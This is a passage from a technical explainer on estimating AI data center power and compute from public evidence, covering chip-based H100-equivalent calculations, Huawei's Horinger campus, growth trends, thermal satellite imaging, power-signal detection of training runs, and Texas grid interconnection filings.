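The IT overhead is the 1.14 from the earlier table of power ratios, and it covers network equipment and other machines outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts the chip model more than the cooling model but can use it less often. It can be used at Abilene because, as Epoch AI notes, Crusoe disclosed 50,000 Blackwell GPUs per building. Blackwell is the Nvidia chip generation that includes the GB200. Dividing 103 MW by 50,000 gives about 2.06 kilowatts per chip, the same as the result from the GB200 figures for the example site. The match is reassuring but not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI used the chip model, among other methods, to settle on Abilene's power.

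Usually the chip count is what the analyst wants to know, and the formula has to run the other way:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of the AI chip alone. Server overhead is the ratio of server power to chip power, which was 1.53 for the GB200. Epoch AI works out this ratio from the datasheets for Nvidia's chips. For other companies' servers, it uses the GB200's combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads. The last step is to convert the number of chips into H100e with the formula given at the start.

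Analysts often guess the chip type from the owner's recent purchases. For example, Epoch AI would assume that a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

Datasheets can lead to errors of a factor of two or more. Nvidia often advertises a chip's speed "with sparsity", a mode that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the advertised speed. AI training rarely uses this mode, so Epoch AI halves such figures, including the H100's advertised 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second. Chip counts can also be ambiguous. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so a report of 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, the smaller number is usually right.

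### Filling 100 MW with Nvidia's newest chips

Vera Rubin is now in full production, so a new 100 MW site might well use its Rubin GPUs. Nvidia's datasheet from June 2026 lists 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second of 8-bit arithmetic per GPU, without sparsity. It also assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in its performance comparisons for one version of the system. With the 1.74 overhead from the GB200, the calculation goes as follows:

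1. IT power per chip: 1,800 W × 1.74 = 3,132 W
2. Number of chips: 100,000,000 W ÷ 3,132 W = about 31,900
3. Peak speed: 31,900 × 17.5 × 10^15 = about 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second
4. H100-equivalents: 5.6 × 10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) = about 282,000

Each Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100e. Using the largest number on the datasheet, 50 × 10^15 for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity, would overstate the site's compute almost threefold.

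Nvidia's own figure is higher. Its product page describes a 100 MW "AI factory" with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and a total speed of 7 × 10^20 FLOP per second, or 354,000 H100e. That allows only 2,500 watts in total per GPU, and less for IT equipment if the 100 MW also covers cooling.

Part of the gap probably comes from the 1.74 figure, which is for the previous generation of servers. Nvidia's figure is also based on its own data center design and a configuration it calls MaxLPS, and the company has an interest in showing how much its customers can fit into a fixed amount of power. Until someone reports the chip count and power of a real Rubin building, 280,000 to 350,000 H100e is a reasonable range.

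The same 100 MW of Blackwell chips at Abilene comes to about 124,000 H100e. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's 8-bit speed at roughly 3.5 times that of the GB200, but each chip draws about 50% more power, so Rubin delivers about 2.3 times as much compute per megawatt. If an analyst measured a building's power perfectly but assumed Blackwell chips when the owner had installed Rubin, the compute estimate would be less than half the true figure.

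Epoch AI states narrower error ranges for compute. It expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80 percent of the time for record-setting sites, and within a factor of 1.5 for others. The range is smaller for record-setting sites because Epoch AI has researched them more and their owners have published more about them.

### Why equal megawatts do not mean equal compute

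In November 2026, Epoch AI applied the whole method to a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Huawei is China's largest developer of AI chips, and American export controls limit the performance and efficiency of the chips it can make. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the South and West zones, cooling towers and chillers crowded the roofs. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and several small chillers, and the analysts could see no cooling equipment on another.

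The North zone has so little cooling that it is unlikely to hold many AI servers, so Cottier and Bye left it out. An estimate based only on the number of buildings would have been too high. The cooling model gave 286 MW of IT power for the four finished buildings in the other two zones.

The chip estimate combines each building's opening date with Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months from sale to installation. Three of the four buildings were running, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

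Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists only 170 MW of IT power for this compute, rising to 216 MW when the fourth building opens. The gap between 216 MW and 286 MW seems to come from empty racks. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76 percent, the reported rack occupancy for the Horinger New Area, and 76 percent of 286 MW is 217 MW. That rate covers the whole district, so these four buildings could be fuller or emptier. Cooling equipment shows how much computing a building can support, but the owner may install less.

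Omaha has 1.4 times as much IT power as Horinger but about 2.5 times as much compute:

| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Worked example with Rubin GPUs | 100 MW | 282,000 | 2,820 |

Abilene's compute per megawatt is 2.6 times Horinger's. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives the same ratio for the hardware, with Nvidia's GB200 rack delivering 2.6 times as many FLOP per watt as Huawei's large 910C system. This agreement supports the chip assumptions but is little evidence for or against the cooling model, because compute per megawatt depends almost entirely on the chips and their servers.

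The age of the chips matters as much as who made them. Omaha's three buildings each have an estimated 79 MW of IT power. According to Epoch AI, the first, which opened in April 2024, holds about 40,000 H100e, roughly the same per megawatt as Horinger. The third, which opened around the end of June 2026, adds about 111,000, or 2.8 times as many, because Epoch AI assumes it contains newer Google TPUs.

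Nobody outside Google has counted those TPUs, and the assumptions behind the estimates change. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated the first two Omaha buildings at 65,000 H100e. By September it had raised the estimate 35 percent, to 88,000, although the buildings had been finished for well over a year. The revision is within the stated factor of 1.5, but it shows that a precise-looking H100e figure may change even when nothing at the site has.

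The main finding about Horinger is much less sensitive to such errors. Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which has the most compute of any in the world. Even at the top of the confidence interval, Horinger would have only about 12 percent. They searched the main Chinese data center hubs and found just two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, VNET's in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu.

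The gap in useful work is probably larger than the H100e ratio, since H100e measures peak speed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, which makes it harder for developers to get close to that peak.

More power will not close the gap quickly. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 351 MW of IT power in early 2028, about twice its current level, but only 141,000 H100e. The next building is due to use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and the projection implies that each is equivalent to about half an H100.

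### How fast the largest sites are growing

Epoch AI has dated estimates for many sites, so it can track the record for the largest single data center. It finds that the compute record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the IT power record every ten months since mid-2024.

| | Compute record | IT power record |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 7 months | 10 months |
| Growth per year | 3.3 times | 2.3 times |
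| Data points | 10 | 6 |
| Growth per year in simulations with added errors | 2.3 to 5.1 times | 1.5 to 2.9 times |
| First value | 80,000 H100e (August 2024) | 237 MW (August 2024) |
| Last value used | 760,000 H100e (May 2026) | 946 MW (June 2026) |

Compute at the largest sites has grown faster than power because each generation of chips does more computation per megawatt, but most of the growth in compute has come from building larger sites. Dividing compute's growth rate by power's suggests that compute per megawatt has risen by a factor of about 1.4 a year, though the site with the most compute is often not the one with the most power.

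Both trends rest on few data points, and for two of the six power records, New Carlisle was already the record holder. To see how much errors in the sites' sizes and dates could change the trends, Epoch AI altered these values randomly and fitted the trends again. This produced the ranges in the table, which Epoch AI describes as illustrations, not formal confidence intervals.

Dates can be as uncertain as power estimates. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had reached 95 MW in July 2025. By November, it had moved the comparable milestone, now 87 MW, ten months later, to May 2026. Horinger never held the record, so the revision did not affect the trend, but a similar revision to a record-setting site would.

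The answer also depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometers apart. In its early 2026 ranking, SemiAnalysis also grouped campuses that work together over fast networks. Data Center Richness reports that this grouping put Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus at the top and New Carlisle fourth, while Epoch AI had New Carlisle as the first site to reach 1 GW.

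Earlier studies found slower growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems was doubling every nine months, and Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* put the doubling time for their power at 13 months. Growth may have sped up since then, but those studies covered a longer period and tracked individual supercomputers, and a campus can hold several of these.

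Epoch AI expects no site to have much more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects compute to return to the trend as two very large campuses open in Iowa and Louisiana. Power may fall further behind, as Epoch AI projects that the record-setting sites of 2028 will have about half the power that the trend predicts. Power doubles only every 20 months in a line fitted to the projected sites. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown because it depends on five projected expansions whose schedules could still change.

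## Telling whether a finished site is running

Cooling equipment indicates a site's capacity, not how much power its computers are drawing at a given moment. Even when every rack is full and every chip is busy, servers draw less than their rated power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a server with Nvidia H100 chips, rated at 10.2 kilowatts, peaked at 8.4 during training. A hall of such servers with a combined rating of 100 MW would draw about 82 MW if every server were training.

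Most of the public evidence shows only whether a building is running, not how much power it is drawing, which is much harder to determine.

### Spinning fans and parked cars

A sharp satellite image can show whether a fan is turning. Many imaging satellites record red, green and blue light on separate rows of detectors, which sweep over the same spot a fraction of a second apart. The three colors line up for anything that stands still, but a turning fan blade moves between one color and the next and leaves a colored smear, which Epoch AI calls a colored motion artifact. If a fan turns twice a second and the detectors pass a tenth of a second apart, the blades turn 72 degrees between colors.

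Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* counts two buildings on Meta's campus in Utah as operational because many of their cooling fans show the artifacts and cars are parked at the entrances. Epoch AI had weaker evidence for Building 5 at Horinger, which it counted as operational in its status entry for August 18, 2026 because the structure was complete and some of the cooling tower fans showed the artifacts.

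A few turning fans do not show that a site is running, because engineers test cooling equipment before the servers carry any load. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* notes artifacts on a small number of fans at Building 1 of Meta's site in Alabama, but still lists the site at 0 MW because construction equipment was present and the land around Building 2 was unfinished. A running site may need only some of its fans on a cold day, so an analyst could also mistake it for one that has not opened.

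FAS considers vehicles weak evidence because they show only that staff are probably on site. It also points out that an analyst can't read a fan's speed from an image. The fans at the two Eagle Mountain buildings therefore show only that the cooling is on, not how much power is being used. Epoch AI lists 133 MW of IT power for the buildings, but that is an estimate of what they can draw.

Drone video shows motion directly. Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to determine when a site is operating and to identify its cooling and power equipment. This requires someone to get close enough to fly the drone, which is much easier in Texas than in Inner Mongolia.

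### What a thermal sensor measures

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. The British company SatVu operates satellites, called HotSats, that measure mid-wave infrared, with wavelengths of about 3 to 5 micrometers. Planck's law gives the amount of radiation at each wavelength:

radiation ∝ 1 ÷ [λ^5 × (e^(14,388 ÷ (λ × T)) − 1)]

Here λ is the wavelength in micrometers and T is the surface temperature in kelvins. At 4 micrometers, a surface at 37 °C gives off about 47 percent more radiation than one at 27 °C. At 10 micrometers, near the wavelengths measured by most satellites that provide free thermal data, the difference is only 17 percent. Shorter wavelengths also allow a sharper image from a telescope of the same width. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), the first HotSat had a resolution of 3.5 meters on a satellite platform weighing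 only 100 kilograms.

A running data center warms its own equipment. The coils of an air-cooled chiller must be hotter than the air that cools them, and transformers give off more heat as their load rises. Exhaust air also warms nearby casings and roof surfaces. A chiller that has been off for a day is about as warm as its surroundings. If half the chillers beside a hall are warm and the rest are not, the owner has probably switched on only part of the building.

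Thermal cameras can show whether a gas turbine is running, as aerial images of xAI's site in Memphis did.

### Why surface temperature doesn't convert into megawatts

Very little of a data center's heat leaves as infrared radiation. Suppose that a site with 100 MW of IT power has a roof of 50,000 square meters, which is 5 °C warmer than it would be with the computers off. At ordinary outdoor temperatures, each square meter radiates about 6 watts more for each degree of warming:

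6 W × 5 × 50,000 = 1.5 MW

A thermal sensor mainly detects the heat a site radiates. Nearly all the rest leaves in moving air and water vapor, which the sensor barely registers. An analyst can't estimate the total by multiplying the radiated heat by a fixed factor, because the share that is radiated varies with the cooling system and the weather.

Air flow is one reason. The heat that a stream of air carries away is:

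heat in watts = air flow in kilograms per second × 1,005 × temperature rise in °C

A data center can remove 100 MW of heat by blowing 10,000 kilograms of air per second through the building and warming it by 10 °C, or by blowing through twice as much air and warming it by 5 °C. A site using the second method would look cooler from orbit at the same power, and satellite images would not show its fan speed.

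Evaporative cooling also makes thermal images harder to interpret. A cooling tower sheds much of its heat by turning water into vapor, which doesn't raise the temperature. A tower under full load can be cooler than the sunlit roof next to it, so one that looks dim in the image may still be in heavy use.

Sun and wind also affect how warm a roof looks. Strong midday sun delivers up to about 1,000 watts per square meter, or 50 MW over the whole example roof. A white roof that absorbs only a fifth of that still takes in 10 MW, several times what the roof radiates because of the computers. Wind cools the roof by an amount that changes from hour to hour. Sunlight also contains some mid-wave infrared, so daytime images mix reflections with the surface's own heat. Bare metal emits little infrared, so it looks colder than it is.

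An analyst could reduce these errors by photographing the same site many times at night, in similar weather, and comparing the images with known loads. That calibration would apply only to that site and that type of cooling.

### The Rockdale image and the HotSat satellites

The best-known thermal image of a data center from space is of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released it in December and said that heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active. The company gave no figure in megawatts and no operating records to check the image against.

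SatVu also described the activity as near-real-time, but the image came from HotSat-1, before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. ESA's *About HotSat-1* says the satellite launched in June 2023 and stopped operating that December, so the image was at least about two years old. It is good evidence that the sensor can pick out warm equipment at a very large site, but weaker evidence about AI data centers, especially those with cooling towers.

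HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* record, it orbits at an altitude of 512 kilometers and crosses the equator at local noon in one direction. It must therefore cross near midnight in the other, and those night passes should be much better for judging activity.

SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes HotSat-2's first images, which showed refineries in Cuba and India and a gas export plant in Australia. The satellite photographed the Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. This is encouraging for dating the start of operations, but refinery furnaces are far hotter than any data center chiller.

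SatVu's HotSat-2 thermal satellite began commercial operations by the end of June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported that HotSat-3 returned its first images in December. SatVu does not seem to have published a HotSat-2 or HotSat-3 image of a data center with a known load.

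The company's claims go well beyond this evidence. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that thermal images can often reveal a site going live days or weeks before any announcement. That is plausible at a known site, because switching on the cooling for a large building is a big change. But SatVu gives no count of correct and missed detections. It also promises oversight "24/7, regardless of weather", but a handful of satellites can't watch a site continuously, and their sensors can't see through thick cloud. Payload reports that SatVu hopes to offer 20 passes a day once it has built a larger constellation.

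Each scene covers 16 square kilometers, enough for a typical campus. A county of 1,900 square kilometers would take about 119 scenes, so these satellites are better for checking known sites than for finding new ones.

The closest thing to an independent test of thermal imaging concerned nuclear sites. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a project to evaluate high-resolution thermal images after HotSat-1's launch. The analysts combined these with ordinary images and open sources, and confirmed that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was likely operating. This supports using thermal images to tell whether a site is running, but a reactor is a different target from a data center, and the result did not include a power estimate. FAS still lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for further research.

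### Free thermal satellites and radar

Free thermal images are much coarser. The thermal pixels of the American Landsat satellites are 100 meters across, and those of Europe's Sentinel-3 satellites are about a kilometer across. ESA's *First thermal images from Sentinel-3C radiometer* introduces the newest Sentinel-3 satellite, which measures land and sea temperatures.

| Satellite | Thermal pixel | Pixels covering a 100,000 m² data center |
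|---|---|---|
| HotSat | 3.5 m | About 8,200 |
| Landsat | 100 m | 10 |
| Sentinel-3 | About 1 km | One-tenth of a pixel |

If chillers 20 °C warmer than their surroundings cover 5 percent of a Landsat pixel, they raise its average temperature by only about 1 °C. New asphalt could warm the pixel as much, and replacing a field with roofs and parking lots may warm the land before any computer is on. A warmer patch in the Landsat archive therefore doesn't show when operations began.

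Radar satellites send out their own microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. An analyst can compare two passes to see whether crews are still moving equipment around a site, which helps date the end of construction in cloudy places. Radar is not useful for telling whether the servers are on, because the echoes depend on the shape and material of a surface, and a warm chiller looks almost the same as a cold one. FAS also lists radar as an area for further research.

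### How training and inference use power

Power readings may reveal what kind of work a site is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results before starting the next step, so their power use rises and falls together, often about once a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, which caused swings of tens of megawatts across the data center.

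Inference is less coordinated than training because servers handle different users' requests at different times, so many of the rises and falls in their power use cancel out. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) predicts smaller swings because a typical inference job may run on fewer synchronized servers. Vercellino and colleagues cite consistent measurements from cloud data centers, where training at its peaks left about 3 percent of the available power unused and inference left about 21 percent.

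Over hours and days, training draws steadier power than inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a nearly constant load that can last for months. Its power sometimes drops toward an idle level of 20 to 25 percent and recovers within seconds. Inference load follows user demand, with clear daily and weekly cycles. The daily pattern is easier to measure than the one-second rhythm but easier to misread. A company that serves several time zones, or runs experiments at night when demand is low, could have a flat load without training a large model.

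Oscillations in grid records need careful interpretation because they can come from computing or from other equipment. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a yearlong record from the Virginia utility Dominion that contained a cycle of about 0.40 hertz, or one every 2.5 seconds. The cycle looked at first like a grid stability problem but turned out to come from the computing workload. Dominion also observed an oscillation near 14.7 hertz that lasted about two hours. The facility's owner traced it to the battery backup units, so it was unrelated to the kind of work the chips were doing.

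A sudden drop in grid load can also be misleading, because the computers can keep working on backup power. On July 22, 2026, a fault on a high-voltage line caused data centers in the PJM region to move about 3,800 MW of load to backup power. Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that a real reduction in computing could leave the same record at the grid connection as such a transfer.

### Published tests of telling them apart

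The most accurate tests on real hardware took measurements very close to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on AI models it had not seen before. The best clue to training was the drop in power during the optimizer update, when the chip adjusts the model's parameters.

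*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tried to reproduce this with the same recordings but a lower sampling rate and fewer features, and reached 91 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp had also built a version that was better at catching disguised training, but on new data it made a more serious error, labeling every sample of declared prefill as training. Prefill is the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt, so an honest operator whose servers did this work would be wrongly flagged.

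A meter for a whole facility is more practical than a probe on every chip, but the signal is harder to read. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for such a meter. The main difficulty is that the time between training steps drifts as chips slow down or network links become congested. The detector therefore follows the rhythm as it changes:

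1. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at frequencies from 0.3 to 1.7 hertz, compared with the median for that frame.
3. It looks for the strongest path through the frames and subtracts a penalty whenever the path jumps to another frequency.
4. It reports training if the average score exceeds a threshold, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that 1 percent of recordings without a main training run cause a false alarm.

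In simulations, the detector found every training run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96 percent at the largest drift of 1.5 hertz. A simpler test for one fixed frequency found 98 percent of runs without drift but only 23 percent with a drift of 0.4 hertz.

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no main training run. Combining the windows over a day prevents most of these. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the combined test raised only three false alarms.

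The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 percent. Hourly electricity data are far too coarse for this method.

The facility-meter results all come from simulated data. The simulated training load uses a model whose settings agree with published power measurements. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which also models training loads, notes that real measurements from the newest data centers were not public. Kimpson and colleagues built the simulated inference load themselves and have not checked it against measured power. This is probably the weakest point, because the false-alarm rate depends on how inference actually draws power. The researchers warn that servers dedicated to prefill, or large batches of inference jobs, could draw power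 in a rhythm like training's. The prefill errors in the chip-level test support this concern.

Some operators could also hide the rhythm unintentionally, because batteries that smooth the load to meet a utility's limits also weaken the signal. Southern Company, an American utility, for example, limits swings at the grid connection to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. In the simulations, deliberate attempts to hide training mostly failed. The most effective one let 13 percent of runs escape detection for a day, but it would also have made training much less efficient.

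### Who can get the readings

Utilities and grid operators are best placed to use these methods. Many already have phasor measurement units, grid sensors that typically report 30 or 60 times a second. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (2026) presents a method that divides such records into periods with similar rhythms, and tests it on Dominion's measurements from data centers. The method can show when the load changed, but an analyst still has to work out why.

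A single training job may also run across several campuses. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes looking for this in SCADA data, the readings that control rooms already collect from substations. It calculates a Synchronization Index from the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of loads varies together:

Synchronization Index = largest eigenvalue ÷ sum of all eigenvalues

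For three substations whose loads vary independently and by similar amounts, the index is about one-third. If the loads rise and fall together, it approaches 1. Hot weather could also raise the index by increasing the cooling load at all three.

Outside researchers can get measurements of individual chips and servers much more easily than readings from a particular site. Vercellino and colleagues have published power traces for H100 servers, sampled every tenth of a second, and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides more traces for fine-tuning and inference. These can help train a detector, but using it on a real campus still requires readings from that campus. Large cloud companies rarely disclose such readings because they consider them commercially sensitive, and companies that rent out data center space often know little about the power use of individual racks and servers.

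## Reading grid filings, permits and on-site power

Utilities and site owners keep most live power readings private, but much of the paperwork for a power connection is public. Before a large data center can run, its developer must apply for electricity and usually for permission to construct buildings, draw water and install engines that pollute the air. These documents contain numbers that images can't show, and many appear before there is anything to photograph. However, they describe the owner's plans, which may be scaled back, delayed or canceled.

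### What each record contains

| Record | What an analyst can learn | Rough time before operation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnection request | Megawatts wanted, area, requested date | Up to 6 years | Cheap to file and easy to duplicate |
| Load forecast | Expected demand across a region | 5 years or more | Repeats errors in the requests |
| Utility contract or rate case | Committed megawatts, new plants and lines | 2 to 5 years | Names and terms are often secret |
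| Tax agreement | Promised investment, owner, schedule | 1 to 4 years | Unclear what the investment covers |
| Air permit | Number and size of generators and turbines | 1 to 3 years | May include equipment that never arrives |
| Water permit | Flow of cooling water | 1 to 3 years | Little use for air-cooled sites |
| Building permit | Floor area, layout, number of buildings | 1 to 3 years | Not every local government publishes it |

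The interconnection request is usually the earliest of these. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. In October 2025, developers of most of the large projects in its queue were asking for power by the second quarter of 2028, and the last by the end of 2031, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. Developers choose these dates, and ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) gives reasons why a customer may not get its full load on the day it requested.

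A signed contract with a utility is stronger evidence because the customer has committed money. AEP Texas, which owns power lines in the south and west of the state, asks for proof of financial capability, upfront construction money, a study fee and proof that the developer controls the land, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. The contracts are often confidential, but utilities report totals to investors.

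Utilities disclose more details in rate cases, where they ask a regulator to approve higher prices or new equipment. To justify the expense, they describe the customers who will use the power. For example, when Entergy Louisiana sought approval for three gas plants totaling about 2.3 GW, it based its case on Meta's Hyperion data center in Richland Parish.

Grid operators combine information from utilities into load forecasts. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reported that ERCOT's preliminary forecast had peak demand reaching 367,790 MW in 2032, more than four times the record at the time, with large projects accounting for more than 250,000 MW. A forecast like this is better evidence of how many developers have applied than of how much power Texas will use.

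Analysts can use a water permit to estimate how much heat a site removes by evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a site that evaporates a million gallons a day (44 liters per second) removes about 106 MW of heat. Cooling towers also drain some water to keep minerals from building up. If the permit covers a supply of a million gallons a day and the towers drain a fifth of it, the estimate drops to about 85 MW.

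A tax agreement can also indicate a data center's rough size. Epoch AI, which used one for Crusoe's Goodnight data center in Texas, estimates capital costs at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. At those rates, a promised investment of $3.8 billion would pay for 100 MW if it includes servers and networks, or about 317 MW if it covers only land, buildings and utility works. The analyst has to find out what the investment covers before calculating the size.

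### Turning a generator list into megawatts

Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air permit for them. The permit lists the number of generators and the size of each. The applications often include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. The generator list is especially useful for Amazon's fanless buildings.

The calculation has two steps:

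Usable backup power = number of generators × rating × share not held as spares

IT power = usable backup power ÷ (peak PUE × share of the site with backup)

Suppose a permit for an Amazon campus lists 60 generators of 2.5 MW each, or 150 MW in total. If a tenth of them are spares, 135 MW is usable. If the generators back up the whole site and peak PUE is 1.2, that supports about 112 MW of IT power. At New Carlisle's ratio of 790 H100e per megawatt, the campus would hold about 89,000 H100e.

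Some permits list a diesel engine's horsepower or the heat in a gas turbine's fuel instead of electrical output. Multiplying horsepower by 0.746 and by a generator efficiency of about 0.95 gives kilowatts of electricity, so a 3,500-horsepower engine drives a generator of roughly 2.5 MW. A turbine that burns 160 million British thermal units of fuel an hour takes in about 47 MW of heat and, at 35 percent efficiency, produces about 16 MW of electricity.

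The least certain number is the share of the site's load that has backup power. This share has been falling at the largest AI sites, probably because a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power failure, whereas a bank's servers have to stay on. If the generators in the example covered only 60 percent of the load, the estimate from the same list would be 188 MW of IT power instead of 112 MW.

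A permit's generator list tends to understate the size of a large site. It can also overstate it if the permit covers later buildings that the owner never puts up. Counting the generators in a recent image shows how many have arrived.

### Why queues overstate what will be built

The queue of interconnection requests in Texas has grown more than twelvefold in under four years.

| Date | Large-load requests in ERCOT's queue |
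|---|---|
| September 2022 | 38 GW |
| End of 2024 | 63 GW |
| November 2025 | 226 GW |
| May 2026 | 439 GW |
| June 2026 | 474 GW |

The two middle figures are from Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. The first and fourth are from the independent tracker LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, which collects the totals from ERCOT's slides. The latest is from ERCOT (2026), which attributes about 90 percent of it to data centers. Demand on the Texas grid reached a record 91.1 GW in July 2026.

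Much of the growth in 2026 came in March, when ERCOT added 137 new submissions totaling about 140 GW, an average of roughly one gigawatt each. At the end of November, Epoch AI listed only one site in the world with more than a gigawatt of IT power.

Developers file so many requests, even without a tenant, because land with a grid connection sells for more than land without one, and filing early costs little compared with the price of a data center. In *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026), James Burke, who runs the power company Vistra, blames speculation by developers for overstated queues across the country, especially in Texas.

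Serious companies inflate the total too. A developer planning one 500 MW campus may apply to four utilities because it doesn't know which can supply power first. The records then show 2,000 MW, of which at least 1,500 MW will never be built. Texas law now requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, but this does not cover a request for the same project in Ohio. Outsiders can't remove the duplicates themselves because ERCOT's rules allow it to publish only total megawatts, not individual projects.

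The figures from Oncor, the utility serving Dallas, are even more lopsided than the statewide ones. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) reports that Oncor had 293 GW of data center requests and 19 GW from other industry at the end of September 2026. Its lines had never carried more than 33.3 GW. Oncor submitted 45 GW, about 14 percent of its queue, for ERCOT's current round of studies.

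PJM has no comparable total, because developers apply to local utilities, which pass their expectations on to PJM for its load forecast. In January 2025, PJM forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with about 30 GW of that from data centers. One of its utilities, AEP Ohio, had about 30 GW of data center requests, compared with roughly 600 MW of data centers connected in central Ohio in 2024. Ohio's regulator then required new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they don't use it, and requests fell by more than half, to 13 GW.

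### How Texas is sorting its requests

Until 2026, ERCOT studied each request separately. ABC13 reported that the system was built for 40 to 50 projects and received 225 new requests in 2025. A study could be out of date almost as soon as it was finished, because another data center nearby had joined the queue.

On June 18, 2026, the state's Public Utility Commission approved a process for studying projects of 75 MW or more in batches, starting with Batch Zero. ERCOT counts a project as base load if it has completed earlier studies that meet certain criteria or already appears in approved transmission plans. Projects classed as studied load compete for whatever capacity the new study finds. The remaining requests have to wait for later batches, the first of which is due to start around June 2027.

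Six weeks later, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the queue. Developers must disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community, or they may lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped approving the start of service for data centers of 75 MW or more. A Texas data center that was finished during the pause and stood idle may therefore have lacked approval rather than chips.

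On September 3, ERCOT told utilities which projects it had provisionally accepted (*Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026). A project that fails verification can still lose its place. The audit report is due on December 10 (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026). If Texas publishes the ownership records, outsiders may be able to match requests to companies for the first time.

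Federal rules deal more with reporting than with who gets connected. The new national registry covers customers of 50 MW or more, so it will include some sites that are too small for the Texas process.

### Discounting the Texas queue

ERCOT's count for April 2026 splits the queue by stage, so an analyst can discount each stage separately. Applications for connection by 2033 totaled 445.8 GW, but only 5.9 GW of large loads were running. Another 3.2 GW had permission to start but had not.

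The example below estimates how much of the April queue will be running by 2033. It uses four assumptions:

- All of the load with permission to start gets built, and everything already running stays.
- Of the projects that have met ERCOT's requirements, 55 percent get built. This is the middle of a Goldman Sachs prediction that 50 to 60 percent of planned data center capacity will come online in the next two years, which Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports.
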